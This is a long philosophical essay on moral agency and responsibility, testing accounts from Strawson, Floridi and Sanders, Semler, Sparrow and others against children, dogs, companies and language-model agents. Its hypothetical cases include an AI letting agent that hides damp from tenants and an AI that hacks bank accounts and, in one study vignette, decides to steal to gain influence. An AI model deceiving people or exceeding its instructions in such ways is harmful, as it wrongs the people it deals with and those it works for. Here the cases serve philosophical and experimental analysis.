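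A psychopath who spends months planning a fraud and enjoys his victim's humiliation shows what he is like, so contempt seems appropriate. But Shoemaker doubts that he is accountable if he can't see other people's feelings as reasons for anything, because to resent him is to demand a regard that he can't give. That would explain why people are torn about psychopaths, whom Schönecker's view excluded altogether and the courts usually punish.

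Daniel Tigard applies the division to machines. Some philosophers fear a "responsibility gap", in which a learning machine does harm its makers could not foresee, so nobody is responsible for it. Tigard thinks people could hold a machine responsible in some of these ways even if it fell short of a human being in others.

Suppose a machine working as a letting agent hides damp from prospective tenants, whichever landlord it works for and whatever the landlord has told it. The deceit seems to come from the machine rather than from anyone's instructions, so it may be attributable to the machine. The machine is answerable if the reasons it gives are the ones that guided it and a better reason would have led it to mention the damp. To be accountable, it would have to be able to treat the tenants' interests as important in themselves, which again raises the question of whether a machine's concern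 for people has to be a feeling.

Even attributability may be harder for a machine to meet than it looks. Watson and Shoemaker require an act to express what the agent values or cares about, and a stable tendency might not be enough for that. Hume's peach tree has a stable tendency to bear good fruit but cares about nothing. Until someone shows that the letting agent cares about anything, a critic of Tigard can say that its deceit is a product defect, like a lock that sticks.

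The division works well for the other test agents. A three-year-old who explains that she took the toy "because I wanted it" is already a little answerable, and she becomes accountable later as she learns to consider her brother. A dog's devotion may be attributable to the dog, though the dog cannot answer for anything. A firm can be answerable through its minutes and its complaints department whether or not it cares about anyone. One account can accept all these results because it applies each condition in the same sense to every agent. But whether something is a moral agent then depends on which kind of responsibility is meant.

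### A person through other persons

Many African philosophers think people achieve personhood through their relations with others, as in the well-known maxim "A person is a person through other persons". Wareham (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, distinguishes two senses of the word. A person in the minimal sense has the high moral status that people usually grant to human beings, while a person in the maximal sense is morally excellent. President Kaunda of Zambia is said to have puzzled his guests by calling Margaret Thatcher "truly a person", which he meant as a great compliment.

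The philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, who uses the maximal sense, holds that people can be better or worse at personhood, and can fail at it. Those who fail keep their rights and duties, so this view avoids White's difficulty about how to blame a bad man. Others also have a strong duty to help him improve. A machine could become a person in this sense only by living well with others over time, so no engineer could build one that was already a person.

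African philosophers disagree about the minimal sense. Godfrey Tangwa rejects thresholds of this kind as shallow and thinks infants and people with severe mental disabilities are owed as much moral consideration as anyone else. On another view, which Oyowe criticises, only a human being can be a person, so no machine could qualify even if it duplicated everything humans do and feel. Wareham also finds that view arbitrary and prefers Thaddeus Metz's theory, which depends on the capacity for harmonious relationships.

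Metz's theory has two conditions: being a *subject* of communal relationships and being an *object* of them. A subject can think of itself and others as "we", work with them towards shared ends, and feel good when their lives go well and bad when they go badly. An object is something that ordinary human beings could include in a "we", sympathise with, and help or harm. A rock is neither, and most wild animals are objects but not subjects. Someone with severe dementia may no longer be a subject, but Metz gives her a higher status than an animal with similar abilities because people identify much more readily with other humans. Wareham leaves open whether a dog that counts a family as its pack should qualify as a person.

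A machine that reasoned flawlessly but could not feel for anyone would therefore fall short, as would one that felt for people but could never arouse their sympathy. Wareham thinks machines could arouse sympathy, since film audiences sympathise with the artificial beings in *Blade Runner* and some people already treat robots as companions. The films are weak evidence, because human actors play most of those characters.

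Showing that a machine could be a subject is harder, since it might only simulate sympathy. Wareham first replies that wrongly denying status is worse than wrongly granting it. The ancient Egyptians' excessive regard for cats was a much smaller wrong than the refusal to treat slaves and women as equals. If a machine gives every appearance of caring about others, people should presume that it does.

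His second reply is that nobody could fake it in practice. He cites Mark Bedau's argument that an unthinking device could pass a conversational test only by storing more pieces of information than there are particles in the universe. Language models have weakened that reply. They write convincing condolences without storing every possible answer, because they have learned general patterns from human writing.

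The first reply is better, but it is about how to treat a possible moral patient. Wrongly treating something as a moral agent carries a different risk. If a court wrongly holds a machine responsible for deceiving a tenant, the company that profited from the deceit may escape responsibility.

### Confucian roles

Confucian role ethics gives relationships a still larger part. Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, who developed it as a reading of early Confucian texts, hold that a person *is* the roles she lives, such as daughter, teacher, neighbour and friend. On their reading, she has no separate self underneath these roles. People grow morally by living their roles better, starting in the family.

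Living a role takes more than performing its tasks. In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that people call a son dutiful for feeding his parents, although they feed their dogs and horses too. He thinks respect makes the difference. A robot that brings an old man his meals on time has done no more than that son. To live the role, it would also have to respect the old man, and it might have to argue with him, since the early texts expect a good son or minister to protest when his father or ruler is about to do wrong.

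Roles also involve obligations on both sides. For example, parents feed a daughter who may one day feed them. It is unclear what the old man would owe the robot, or how the robot could use it. A language-model agent that tutors in one conversation and books travel in the next has jobs, but hardly roles in this sense. An agent that taught the same pupil for ten years, remembered her mistakes and changed its methods because of her would be a better candidate for having a role.

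Other scholars, such as Bryan Van Norden, read the early Confucians as virtue ethicists who saw roles as settings in which people develop and exercise their own traits. These scholars can cite Mencius, a later Confucian, who says that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. Mencius calls such feelings the sprouts from which virtue grows. On this reading, a machine would need these feelings first, and giving it a role could not supply them. Ames and Rosemont could reply that the feelings develop within the role, but they would still expect the robot to have them eventually.

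JeeLoo Liu has proposed rules for a Confucian robot that require less. Its first duty is to fulfil the role people assign it, and it must refuse to help them do wrong. A robot could follow both rules, and so behave well by Confucian standards, while remaining a tool rather than a person.

Role ethics faces a similar problem about people wrongly denied standing, because communities have assigned people the role of slave or obedient wife. If a woman were only her roles, it would be hard to say how such a role harmed *her*. Ames and Rosemont can reply that she is also a sister, a mother and a friend, and that the unjust role damages her in all these roles. But the claim that a good role would suit her better seems to rely on something about her that the roles did not create.

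### Whether people blame AI systems

Psychologists have begun to measure whether people blame AI systems. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78.4 out of 100 and the user's at 45. About 160 other people then each read one of three versions of the story.

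| Who decided what | Mean blame for the AI | Mean blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the means, but choosing the goal as well did not increase the blame further. In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants judged the human more harshly than the AI even when both had made the same decision. Earlier findings conflict. Some experimenters found that people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, while Stuart and Kneer found in 2021 that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision.

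Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases, which included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a loss of data. After some training in what counts as legal fault, they divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Thirty-six per cent of the jurors gave the AI a share. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and had to divide the fault again without it. Where the AI had received a share, some of the blame moved to the victim or the user in between 27 and 73 per cent of judgements, depending on the method of calculation.

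Because the percentages had to add up to 100, the AI's share had to go to the other parties. Some jurors now blamed the victims more, even though the victims had done nothing more than before. At least part of the blame people report seems to depend on who is listed on the form.

These numbers cannot show whether an AI deserves blame. Nguyen and colleagues measured legal fault, which depends on care, causation and what someone could foresee, not on ill will. Carro and Lagnado asked about blame, but people also blame things that are not moral agents, such as a car's brakes after a crash. Their stories also took for granted abilities that are disputed in real systems. In the last version, the AI works out that money would bring it influence and decides to steal, so readers did not have to judge whether a real system can decide anything.

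The participants could all sincerely resent the AI and still be wrong, as the villagers were about the pig. Only someone who thinks attitudes create agency could treat a survey as the answer, and she would have to say how much blame is enough, since even the AI that merely followed instructions to hack the accounts scored 47 for blame.

Experiments could do more to show what people think blame requires. Researchers could tell half the participants that the system cannot understand a complaint or change because of one, and see whether those participants blamed it less. If they did, they would be treating that inability as an exemption, much as Strawson described. Their blame would then depend on believing that the system has these abilities, and they would have reason to withdraw it if that belief proved false.

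## Criteria that leave out consciousness

If people should blame only agents that have certain abilities, philosophers have to identify those abilities. Many would include phenomenal consciousness, or would say that the other abilities depend on it. Philosophers who want to leave it out either redefine "moral agent" or keep the usual meaning and argue that an agent could have every necessary ability without feeling anything.

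### The standard account

Kenneth Himma sets out the conditions for moral agency that he thinks most philosophers accept. A moral agent must first be an agent, meaning it performs acts. Dogs perform acts, but trees do not, because growing leaves is not an act. A moral agent must also be accountable for what it does, which Himma thinks requires two capacities.

One is free choice. At the very least, the agent itself must be the direct cause of what it does. If someone injects you with a drug that makes you uncontrollably angry, you have not freely chosen to smash the plates. The other capacity is knowing right from wrong, which Himma connects with rationality, since people can deliberate about reasons and dogs cannot. He divides this knowledge into four abilities:

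- understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" well enough to use them
- grasping basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it
- noticing the facts that make a rule relevant, such as that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head
- applying the rule correctly in clear cases, for example by seeing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone.

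None of these conditions mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks it is reasonable to say that they all presuppose it. He adds that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame.

A language-model agent can now do well on written tests of all four abilities, so whether it counts as a moral agent depends largely on whether Himma is right about consciousness. His point about pride and shame shows at most that praising an unfeeling agent would be useless. That does not settle the matter, because the man who confessed to fraud on his deathbed was responsible even though blaming him was useless. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, similarly argues that a machine could be responsible whether or not anyone could punish it.

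### Mindless morality

Philosophers writing about animals and the environment have greatly enlarged the class of moral patients, but the class of moral agents has stayed almost entirely human. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, want to enlarge that class too. They propose a "mindless morality", in which a moral agent is a source of good or evil and does not need free will, mental states or responsibility.

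Their proposal relies on *levels of abstraction*. A level of abstraction is the set of features, or observables, that someone uses to describe a thing. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, repeat an example of Floridi's about tomatoes. A farmer and a botanist may disagree about whether a tomato is a vegetable or a fruit because they classify it by different features. Similarly, Floridi and Sanders think that whether something is an agent depends on the level at which someone describes it. At the chosen level, an agent must meet three criteria:

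- *Interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A stone meets none of these criteria. A pendulum is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable, and Floridi counts a thermostat as interactive and adaptable but not autonomous. A program that sorts job applications can meet all three.

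Floridi and Sanders use a threshold defined on the observables to tell good agents from evil ones. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. They think this works particularly well for software, where the observables are numbers.

### A medicine dispenser

Suppose a machine on a hospital ward gives a patient a painkiller in doses of 1,000 milligrams, with a threshold of 4,000 milligrams per calendar day. The machine is interactive because it responds when the patient enters a pain score. It is autonomous because it releases doses on schedule without anyone pressing a button. It is adaptable because it changes the schedule based on past scores.

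At first the machine gives a dose every six hours, at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., for a total of 4,000 milligrams a day, which is within the threshold. After two days of high pain scores, it shortens the interval to five hours. On Wednesday it gives doses at midnight, 5 a.m., 10 a.m., 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., for a total of 5,000 milligrams. By Floridi and Sanders's definition, the machine was good until the 8 p.m. dose exceeded the threshold, and evil from then on.

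The verdict changes if the hospital chooses other observables. If it records only the size of each dose and sets the threshold at 1,000 milligrams, the machine never violates the threshold and is good. An engineer who reads the program may find a fixed formula that turns pain scores into intervals. At her level of description the rules never change, so the machine is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

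The definition is also very strict, because a nurse who miscounted once in thirty years would count as just as evil as the machine. And someone has to choose the threshold. Doctors set it at 4,000 milligrams to protect patients, so it reflects a moral judgement that the machine did not make.

Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. The dispenser is accountable for the overdose in the sense that the overdose came from it, so the hospital can correct the machine or take it out of use. It is not responsible, because it makes no sense to blame a machine that intended nothing. The distinction is useful when a large system causes harm that no single person intended. Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, suggests that there is probably more moral agency in governments, companies and other groups than in the lives of millions of individuals.

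Holding a machine accountable could also give people an excuse to overlook human responsibility. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) discusses whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Floridi and Sanders's distinction doesn't imply that the designer is free of responsibility. But a hospital satisfied with finding the dispenser accountable might never ask who let it shorten the interval without a daily limit.

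### Whether the new concept changes the subject

Floridi and Sanders's moral agents need not act for moral reasons or be responsible for what they do. This definition requires little more than being an ethical impact agent, the lowest of Moor's grades. Floridi and Sanders give "moral agent" a new technical meaning, as physicists did with "work". That is legitimate, but showing that a machine is a moral agent in the new sense does not answer whether it could be one in the ordinary sense.

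Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri object that the three criteria describe behaviour, not action. To explain why someone drank a glass of milk, people mention what she believed and wanted, such as that she was thirsty and thought it would help. A system that rejects a job applicant may do him a serious injustice, but its interactivity, autonomy and adaptability do not show that it has any idea of justice.

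To critics who require intentions and free will, Floridi replies that mental states make poor criteria because nobody has reliable access to them, except perhaps to their own. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri respond that no one directly feels another person's pain either, yet the pain is real and matters morally. They are right that the difficulty of detecting something is no reason to think it is absent or unimportant. If Karli promises to repay Jan's loan without intending to, her promise is false even though Jan cannot see what she intends.

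They also think that Floridi moves too quickly from "this is a moral agent at a certain level of abstraction" to "this is a moral agent". Describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker does not give it a mind. They cite Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller, who argue that morality already belongs to a particular level, with its own concepts, so we can't extend it to machines just by changing levels.

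Floridi and Sanders could deny making this mistake. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), they call their method "epistemological levellism", which suggests that levels are ways of knowing a thing and do not change what it is. But then they have to justify their choice of level by the purpose of the description. A biologist who studies ancestry, for example, has good reason to class whales with mammals. If the hospital wants to prevent overdoses, it may need to observe only the doses and their times. If it wants to decide whom to blame, it also needs to know whether the agent could recognise a reason, which the three criteria leave out.

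Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri suggest that such machines have a moral *role* without being moral agents. Their examples are a car that prompts its driver to fasten the seat belt and a lending program that removes racial or religious discrimination. This seems a better description of the dispenser. They then defend the standard account by arguing that agency requires beliefs, desires and intentions. That might be true even if agency didn't require consciousness, since these states may not have to feel like anything.

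### Four capacities without feeling

Semler argues that moral agents do not need phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. She imagines philosophers helping to build a robot meant to be a moral agent, with the one restriction that it cannot have such experience. The robot would still have access consciousness, which means that information in one part of the system is available to other parts, such as memory and reasoning. Semler thinks it could have the four capacities that moral agency requires.

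The robot must be able to act. On the usual theory, an action is something an agent does because of her beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that beliefs and desires need not involve any feeling. For example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it is like to have that belief. Thea may want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. Some theories connect desire with pleasure, but Semler replies that if getting what you want causes the pleasure, the pleasure is separate from the desire.

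The robot must have moral concepts, meaning that it can use them accurately and in sophisticated ways. Pain is a difficult case, since it seems that you have to feel pain to know what it is. But when your neighbour breaks his wrist, you apply the concept to him without feeling his pain. The robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. The philosopher Rodogno compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind woman who identifies colours with a device, and says that neither fully grasps the concepts. Semler thinks Rodogno asks too much, because the blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and even why it does.

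The robot must also respond to moral reasons. Suppose Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a slower path and hurt nobody. He has to notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against the quick path, and be able to change his route because of it. He would also have to choose differently if the facts were different. People often notice such things through their feelings, but Semler argues that the same information can come from other sources, such as a description or a brain scan.

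Finally, the robot must understand morality, not just follow rules. Semler takes her standard for this from Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, put it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. If the robot understands that reading a flatmate's diary betrays her trust, it should be able to work out what is wrong with reading her messages, and see that the objection no longer applies if she has published the diary.

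Elisa Aaltola argues that moral agency requires *affective* empathy, feeling something of what another person feels. She points out that psychopaths are good at *cognitive* empathy, working out what someone feels, but poor at the affective kind. Semler replies that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents. If they are not moral agents at all, the reason could be another of their impairments, such as a general difficulty in governing themselves.

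Most of Semler's examples of understanding without experience involve people who lack one particular experience. For instance, a man can understand the moral significance of what women face at work, and people can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine how an octopus feels. The people in these examples are all conscious, as she admits, so they may draw on feelings of their own.

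### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz defends that possibility in a 2021 article that Semler discusses at length. She calls algorithms "moral zombies", after the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that does everything a human being does but has no experiences. She argues that without sentience, algorithms have neither autonomy nor responsiveness to reasons. Véliz thinks an agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it need not have felt every kind of pain. On her account, when people consider doing something, they imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this makes them "feel the pull" of the reasons.

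Semler asks us to imagine a zombie that has harmed someone. It can say why it did so, explain why the act was wrong, and offer to compensate the victim. She does not see why its ignorance of how harm feels should excuse it.

She says that if only feelings could move people to act morally, they would help others only for the sake of their own feelings, a form of egoism that most philosophers reject. A nonconscious agent could still desire other people's well-being. It might even have more desires for others than for itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own.

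The point about egoism doesn't count against Véliz's view, because she can hold that feeling is necessary for concern without holding that people are concerned only about their feelings. A woman who winces at the thought of a child's burnt hand may move the kettle for the child's sake, not to spare herself the wince. The feeling may be how she grasps that the burn would matter.

Semler also considers the objection that her robot is not a true moral agent, because only *conscious* intentional actions make someone a genuine source of action. She replies that the critic might then have to deny that people are moral agents whenever they act without conscious attention. But the critic can avoid this by using Semler's own distinction between having a capacity and exercising it. A nurse who washes her hands automatically is still a conscious being, even when she isn't paying attention to what she's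 doing. Semler's stronger reply is that if the robot can do everything else that moral agency requires, the critic has to explain what consciousness adds.

Véliz could say that consciousness makes things matter to the agent. Suppose a robot nurse desires its patients' comfort, where a desire is just a state that makes it work towards something. If an engineer reversed the setting, the robot would work just as hard for their discomfort. Knowing what pain is like would not guarantee concern for the patients, since a sadist knows what pain is like and wants other people to feel it. Reversing one setting would also not change the robot completely if it still believed that patients want pain to stop and that causing pain is wrong, because it would then have reasons to object to what it was doing.

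They therefore disagree about whether a state that functions exactly like concern, including by making the agent object to cruelty, is concern even if the agent feels nothing. A functionalist will say that it is. Semler recognises that philosophers who base responsibility on emotion, such as Strawson and Shoemaker, need not be persuaded. She also recognises that her claim is partly speculative because no agent of this kind exists. Her argument is most convincing against people who accept the four capacities as sufficient but also require consciousness without saying why.

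### Companies and their conscious members

Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in 2011 that organised groups can be agents in their own right, and that companies can be responsible for what they do. The idea is easiest to see in a decision that no member of the group would have made alone. Suppose a firm's policy is to recall a heater only if the heater is faulty, a recall would prevent injuries, and the firm can afford it. Its three directors disagree:

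| | Is it faulty? | Would a recall prevent injuries? | Can the firm afford it? | So, recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the three questions separately and accepts the conclusion its answers imply, the firm recalls the heater, even though every director would have left it on sale. A customer who asks why will get three judgements that no single director holds all of. So the firm seems to respond to reasons of its own.

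Someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness can still reply that a company's members supply it. Semler accepts that this leaves a role for consciousness in producing group agency, so she does not base her argument on companies. But in the heater case, the directors consciously answered the separate questions, and none of them consciously reached the conclusion. The defender therefore has to say that consciousness somewhere in the process is enough.

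If the directors retired one by one and the firm replaced each with software that voted exactly as that director would have, the firm's reasons and decisions would stay the same. But if a moral agent must have conscious members, the firm would stop being one when the last director left. If Cleo would have lain awake thinking about a burnt child and reopened the question the next morning, the software that replaced her would also have to reopen it, but nobody would have lain awake. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether that difference matters.

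The reply about members does not apply to a language-model agent. Conscious people wrote the text the model learned from, but they do not take part in its decisions the way directors take part in a firm's.

### The test agents

Applied to the five test agents, the three accounts would probably give these verdicts:

| | Himma | Floridi and Sanders | Semler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
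| Three-year-old | Not yet | Yes | Not yet |
| Dog | No | Yes | No |
| Company | Only if its members' consciousness counts | Yes | Undecided |
| Language-model agent | Not unless it is conscious | Yes | Possible in principle |

At a suitable level of abstraction, Floridi and Sanders count anything that interacts, acts unprompted and learns as a moral agent. This includes animals. They do not think that being a moral agent makes something responsible for its actions, so they can call a dog a moral agent without blaming it for what it does. But their account cannot explain what changes morally as a three-year-old grows up, because she already meets all three criteria.

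Semler's thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A *deontic* moral agent can do something morally wrong, while a *responsible* moral agent can also be to blame for it. A gust of wind that destroys a house does nothing wrong. A three-year-old who hits her brother might do wrong before she can be responsible for it, and so might a machine. Semler thinks such machines could create real responsibility gaps.

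She argues that existing language models are not agents of either kind. In her view they lack beliefs, desires and intentions, and show only minimal moral competence. She argues that they lack these mental states under two theories of mind: interpretivism, on which having a belief means behaving in patterns that the belief makes sense of, and representationalism, on which it means having the right internal representations. The thesis dates from January 2025, and newer systems could most easily change her conclusion under interpretivism. An agent that works on a task for hours, keeps notes, and revises its plan when something fails gives an observer much more behavior to interpret than a chatbot that answers one question at a time. Longer tasks do not show whether it has the right internal representations.

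### Duties without claims

If an agent could be responsible without feeling anything, it might have duties to people who owed it nothing in return. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) explore this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. A newborn baby is a moral patient without being a moral agent, but the usual assumption is that nothing can be a moral agent without also being a moral patient.

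Formosa and colleagues question this assumption with an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. A being is a moral patient only if it can consciously register that its interests are being served or frustrated.
2. Some limited form of moral agency may be possible without consciousness, for example in a machine that weighs moral considerations well across many new situations.
3. Such a machine would be a moral agent but not a moral patient.

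The first premise does not require pleasure or pain. Formosa and colleagues imagine a "Vulcan" who has no pleasant or unpleasant experiences but is still aware when his plans fail, and they count him as a moral patient. They admit that this premise needs more defence than they give it. They think current machines lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, which adjusts its own behaviour to survive.

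In *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, Steve Torrance examines what he calls the Organic view, which holds that machines without sentience could be neither full moral agents nor proper objects of moral concern for their own sake. Tollon rejects this link between agency and moral concern, and argues that machines may become agents well before anyone has reason to treat them as objects of moral concern.

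According to Formosa and colleagues, Floridi and Sanders called the idea of an agent that is not a patient "utterly unrealistic", because nothing could affect such an agent. But someone can affect a dispenser by dropping it without wronging it. In Floridi's wider theory, everything that exists is information with some value of its own, and damaging it is a kind of harm. In that sense, both the dispenser and a stone are patients. But if a patient is a being whose treatment matters for its own sake because things can go well or badly for it, a nonconscious agent may not be one.

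A Kantian could not easily separate moral agency from moral standing. Since Kant bases dignity on the capacity for morality, an agent with that capacity would be an end in itself even if it felt nothing. Tonkens's complaint about building moral machines to serve human purposes would then apply to it. If Formosa and colleagues are right, the complaint would not apply, because using a being *merely* as a means is objectionable only if what people do to it matters for its own sake.

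Semler argues that an agent's lack of consciousness can disqualify it from some roles in the moral community even though it is still a moral agent. On this view, someone who objects to a robot judge, for example, cannot simply say that it is not a moral agent. They might say instead that a person facing prison should have a judge who knows what losing years of one's life would be like.

### What remains of Kant and Aristotle

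Floridi and Sanders keep almost nothing of Kant's except the word "autonomy", which they define so broadly that it applies to a pendulum. Their threshold measures conformity with duty, so Kant's merchant meets it as long as his prices stay fair, whatever his reasons. They keep little more of Aristotle. Adaptability resembles habituation in that experience changes later behaviour, but the dispenser also counted as adapting when it learned to give overdoses.

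Semler keeps much more of Kant's account. Her robot can act on its own idea of a rule, as Kant requires of a being with a will. It believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps. A Kantian would object that an agent who acts from duty does not need a prior desire to do what is right. Semler could drop the desire, since she cites the Kantian view of motivation in her own support. Her omission of self-legislation is more important. Her four capacities require an agent to recognise moral reasons and respond to them, but not to give itself the law, so a Kantian would have to add a fifth. Those who agree with Schönecker would add a sixth, the capacity for moral feeling, which the robot could not have.

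Her criteria fit Aristotle's account of choice fairly well. The robot can notice the particulars of a situation, deliberate about them, and act on the resulting desire. It could not take pleasure in acting well, as a virtuous person does, but most adult moral agents are not fully virtuous either.

If the robot had no life that could go well or badly, it would lack Aristotle's reason to be honest. It could still be honest because dishonesty hurts other people, which is the reason many humans would give first.

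## Separate accounts for people and machines

"Agent" may mean something different in "human moral agent" and "artificial moral agent", just as it does when a chemist calls bleach an oxidising agent and a footballer has an agent who negotiates his contracts. Nobody looks for one set of conditions that covers both bleach and the negotiator. If the moral terms differ in the same way, White's third response, giving up on a comprehensive account, need not be a failure. One account would explain how people act and answer for what they do, another would explain what machines contribute, and neither would have to cover the other's cases.

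To show that the distinction is more than a difference in wording, defenders of separate accounts have to find a feature of human moral agency that makes no sense for a machine.

### Decisions that nobody else can make

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, draws on Raimond Gaita's view that ethics is personal in a way that science is not. Sparrow imagines a man called Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car crash. If the doctors stop treating Zack, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Zack left no instructions, and Adam is his only child. Adam asks a phone app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethics experts would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps soundly.

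Most readers, Sparrow hopes, will find this shallow. Yet nobody would criticise Adam for letting an app work out the interest on a mortgage, or for trusting a good mechanic about his car. Anyone competent could do that reasoning in his place, and if the answer turned out wrong, he could tell himself that he had taken good advice. He cannot console himself in this way about his father. Sparrow's argument goes roughly like this:

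1. A moral decision belongs to the person who faces it. She can ask for advice, but if she chooses badly, the remorse will be hers.
2. The weight of moral advice depends partly on whether the adviser stands behind her words, and her life and manner show whether she does.
3. It makes sense to call someone wise or remorseful only if people could tell the real thing from an imitation. They tell by faces, voices and conduct in a shared life.
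4. Machines have no such faces or lives, and no amount of output could settle whether a machine that apologised felt anything.
5. So a machine can be neither wise nor foolish, and it cannot feel remorse. What it decides is never a decision *for it*, and it is not a moral agent.

On this view, a machine can advise Adam only in the way a book can, and the people who design or use the machine are responsible for what it does.

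An anonymous adviser is a good test of the premise about advice. The adviser's life matters most when the person being advised has to take the adviser's word for something. Suppose Adam finds an unsigned note in his coat at the hospital. It points out that his father, Zack, argued all his life for helping the greatest number but always put his own family first. Adam can check this against what he remembers, and it may change how he sees the decision. The point would be just as good if a language model had written the note. But if the note said "You will regret it more if you let him go", Adam would want to know who wrote it and what that person had been through.

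Suppose Zack has an eighteen-year-old granddaughter who has never lost anyone. By Sparrow's standard she has little moral authority, and Adam may learn nothing from her about grief. But if Adam had died in the crash and the doctors had turned to her, the decision would have been hers, and so would any remorse. She is a moral agent despite having little moral authority, so moral authority is not a condition of moral agency, and the argument has to rely on its claims about remorse.

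Sparrow requires a machine's face and body to be expressive enough, but not just like ours. People born with paralysed faces show remorse through their voices and what they do in the months afterwards. If conduct over time can show remorse, a machine with a long memory might show it too. Sparrow would reply that people see one another's feelings rather than infer them from evidence, and doubt them only for a special reason, whereas their doubt about a machine would never end. That is probably true of most people now, but it doesn't show that their reactions to machines are right.

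Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, questions whether an agent needs remorse. People mostly do wrong through selfishness, impulse or inattention, and the thought of feeling guilty helps to restrain them. A machine might notice what matters and act on it without that help. Gogoshin also changes Adam's story so that, instead of tossing a coin, he asks Hal, an AI that has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Gogoshin sees nothing wrong in this, since the decision is still Adam's. That seems right if Adam uses the prediction to help him deliberate. But if Hal predicts that he will keep Zack alive because he dreads feeling guilty, Adam may have good reason not to do what Hal predicts.

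*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) extends the argument to ordinary statements. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, Sparrow and Flenady hold that to assert something is to make a commitment that others can hold you to. On their view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no thought of grabbing her favourite toy and running, does not really mean what she says. They argue that because machines cannot be responsible for their statements, those statements give nobody a reason to believe anything until a person vouches for them. This goes too far, because a thermometer you find in a drawer can give you good reason to think you have a fever if it has always agreed with other thermometers. And a language-model agent that reported a fire, rang the fire brigade and unlocked the doors would at least be acting on what it said, unlike the two-year-old.

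### Moral factors

Machines affect who gets hurt even if they make no moral decisions, and an account of machines should explain how. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) offers such an account. Brey keeps the two usual conditions for moral agency, acting for moral reasons and being responsible, and lists a third, that other people expect a moral agent to behave morally. He thinks only rational adults meet these conditions, and he excludes young children, animals and inanimate objects.

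Some philosophers had gone much further and called ordinary artefacts moral agents. Bruno Latour pointed out that a police officer, a road sign and a speed bump can all enforce the same rule to drive slowly. Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson argued that a speed bump, unlike a pothole, is an agent because designers gave it the purpose of slowing cars. Brey replies that the intention belongs to the designers and traffic planners. He adds that people can argue with a driver but can only build, change or remove a speed bump, a difference that is easy to miss if both are called agents.

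Brey calls the speed bump a *moral factor*, which is anything in a network of people and things that helps to determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. A factor can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump is an intentional positive factor in road safety, and a pothole that slows traffic is an accidental one. He calls the study of such networks *structural ethics* and intends it to work alongside the ethics of individual people.

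Suppose a housing association uses a language-model agent to sort repair requests. A tenant writes that her bathroom is damp and that she gets headaches when the boiler is on. The form allows one category per request, so the agent files hers under damp, which means a three-week wait. The staff have a target for closing requests quickly, and nobody rereads the non-urgent ones. The boiler is leaking carbon monoxide. One night an alarm left by an earlier tenant wakes her, and she gets out.

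| Part of the network | Effect on the tenant's safety | Did anyone intend that effect? | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form with one category | Negative | No | Allow several categories |
| Language-model agent | Negative | No | Have it flag any mention of illness |
| Target for closing requests | Negative, through the staff's behaviour | No | Count missed dangers as well |
| Alarm | Positive | Yes | Put one in every home |

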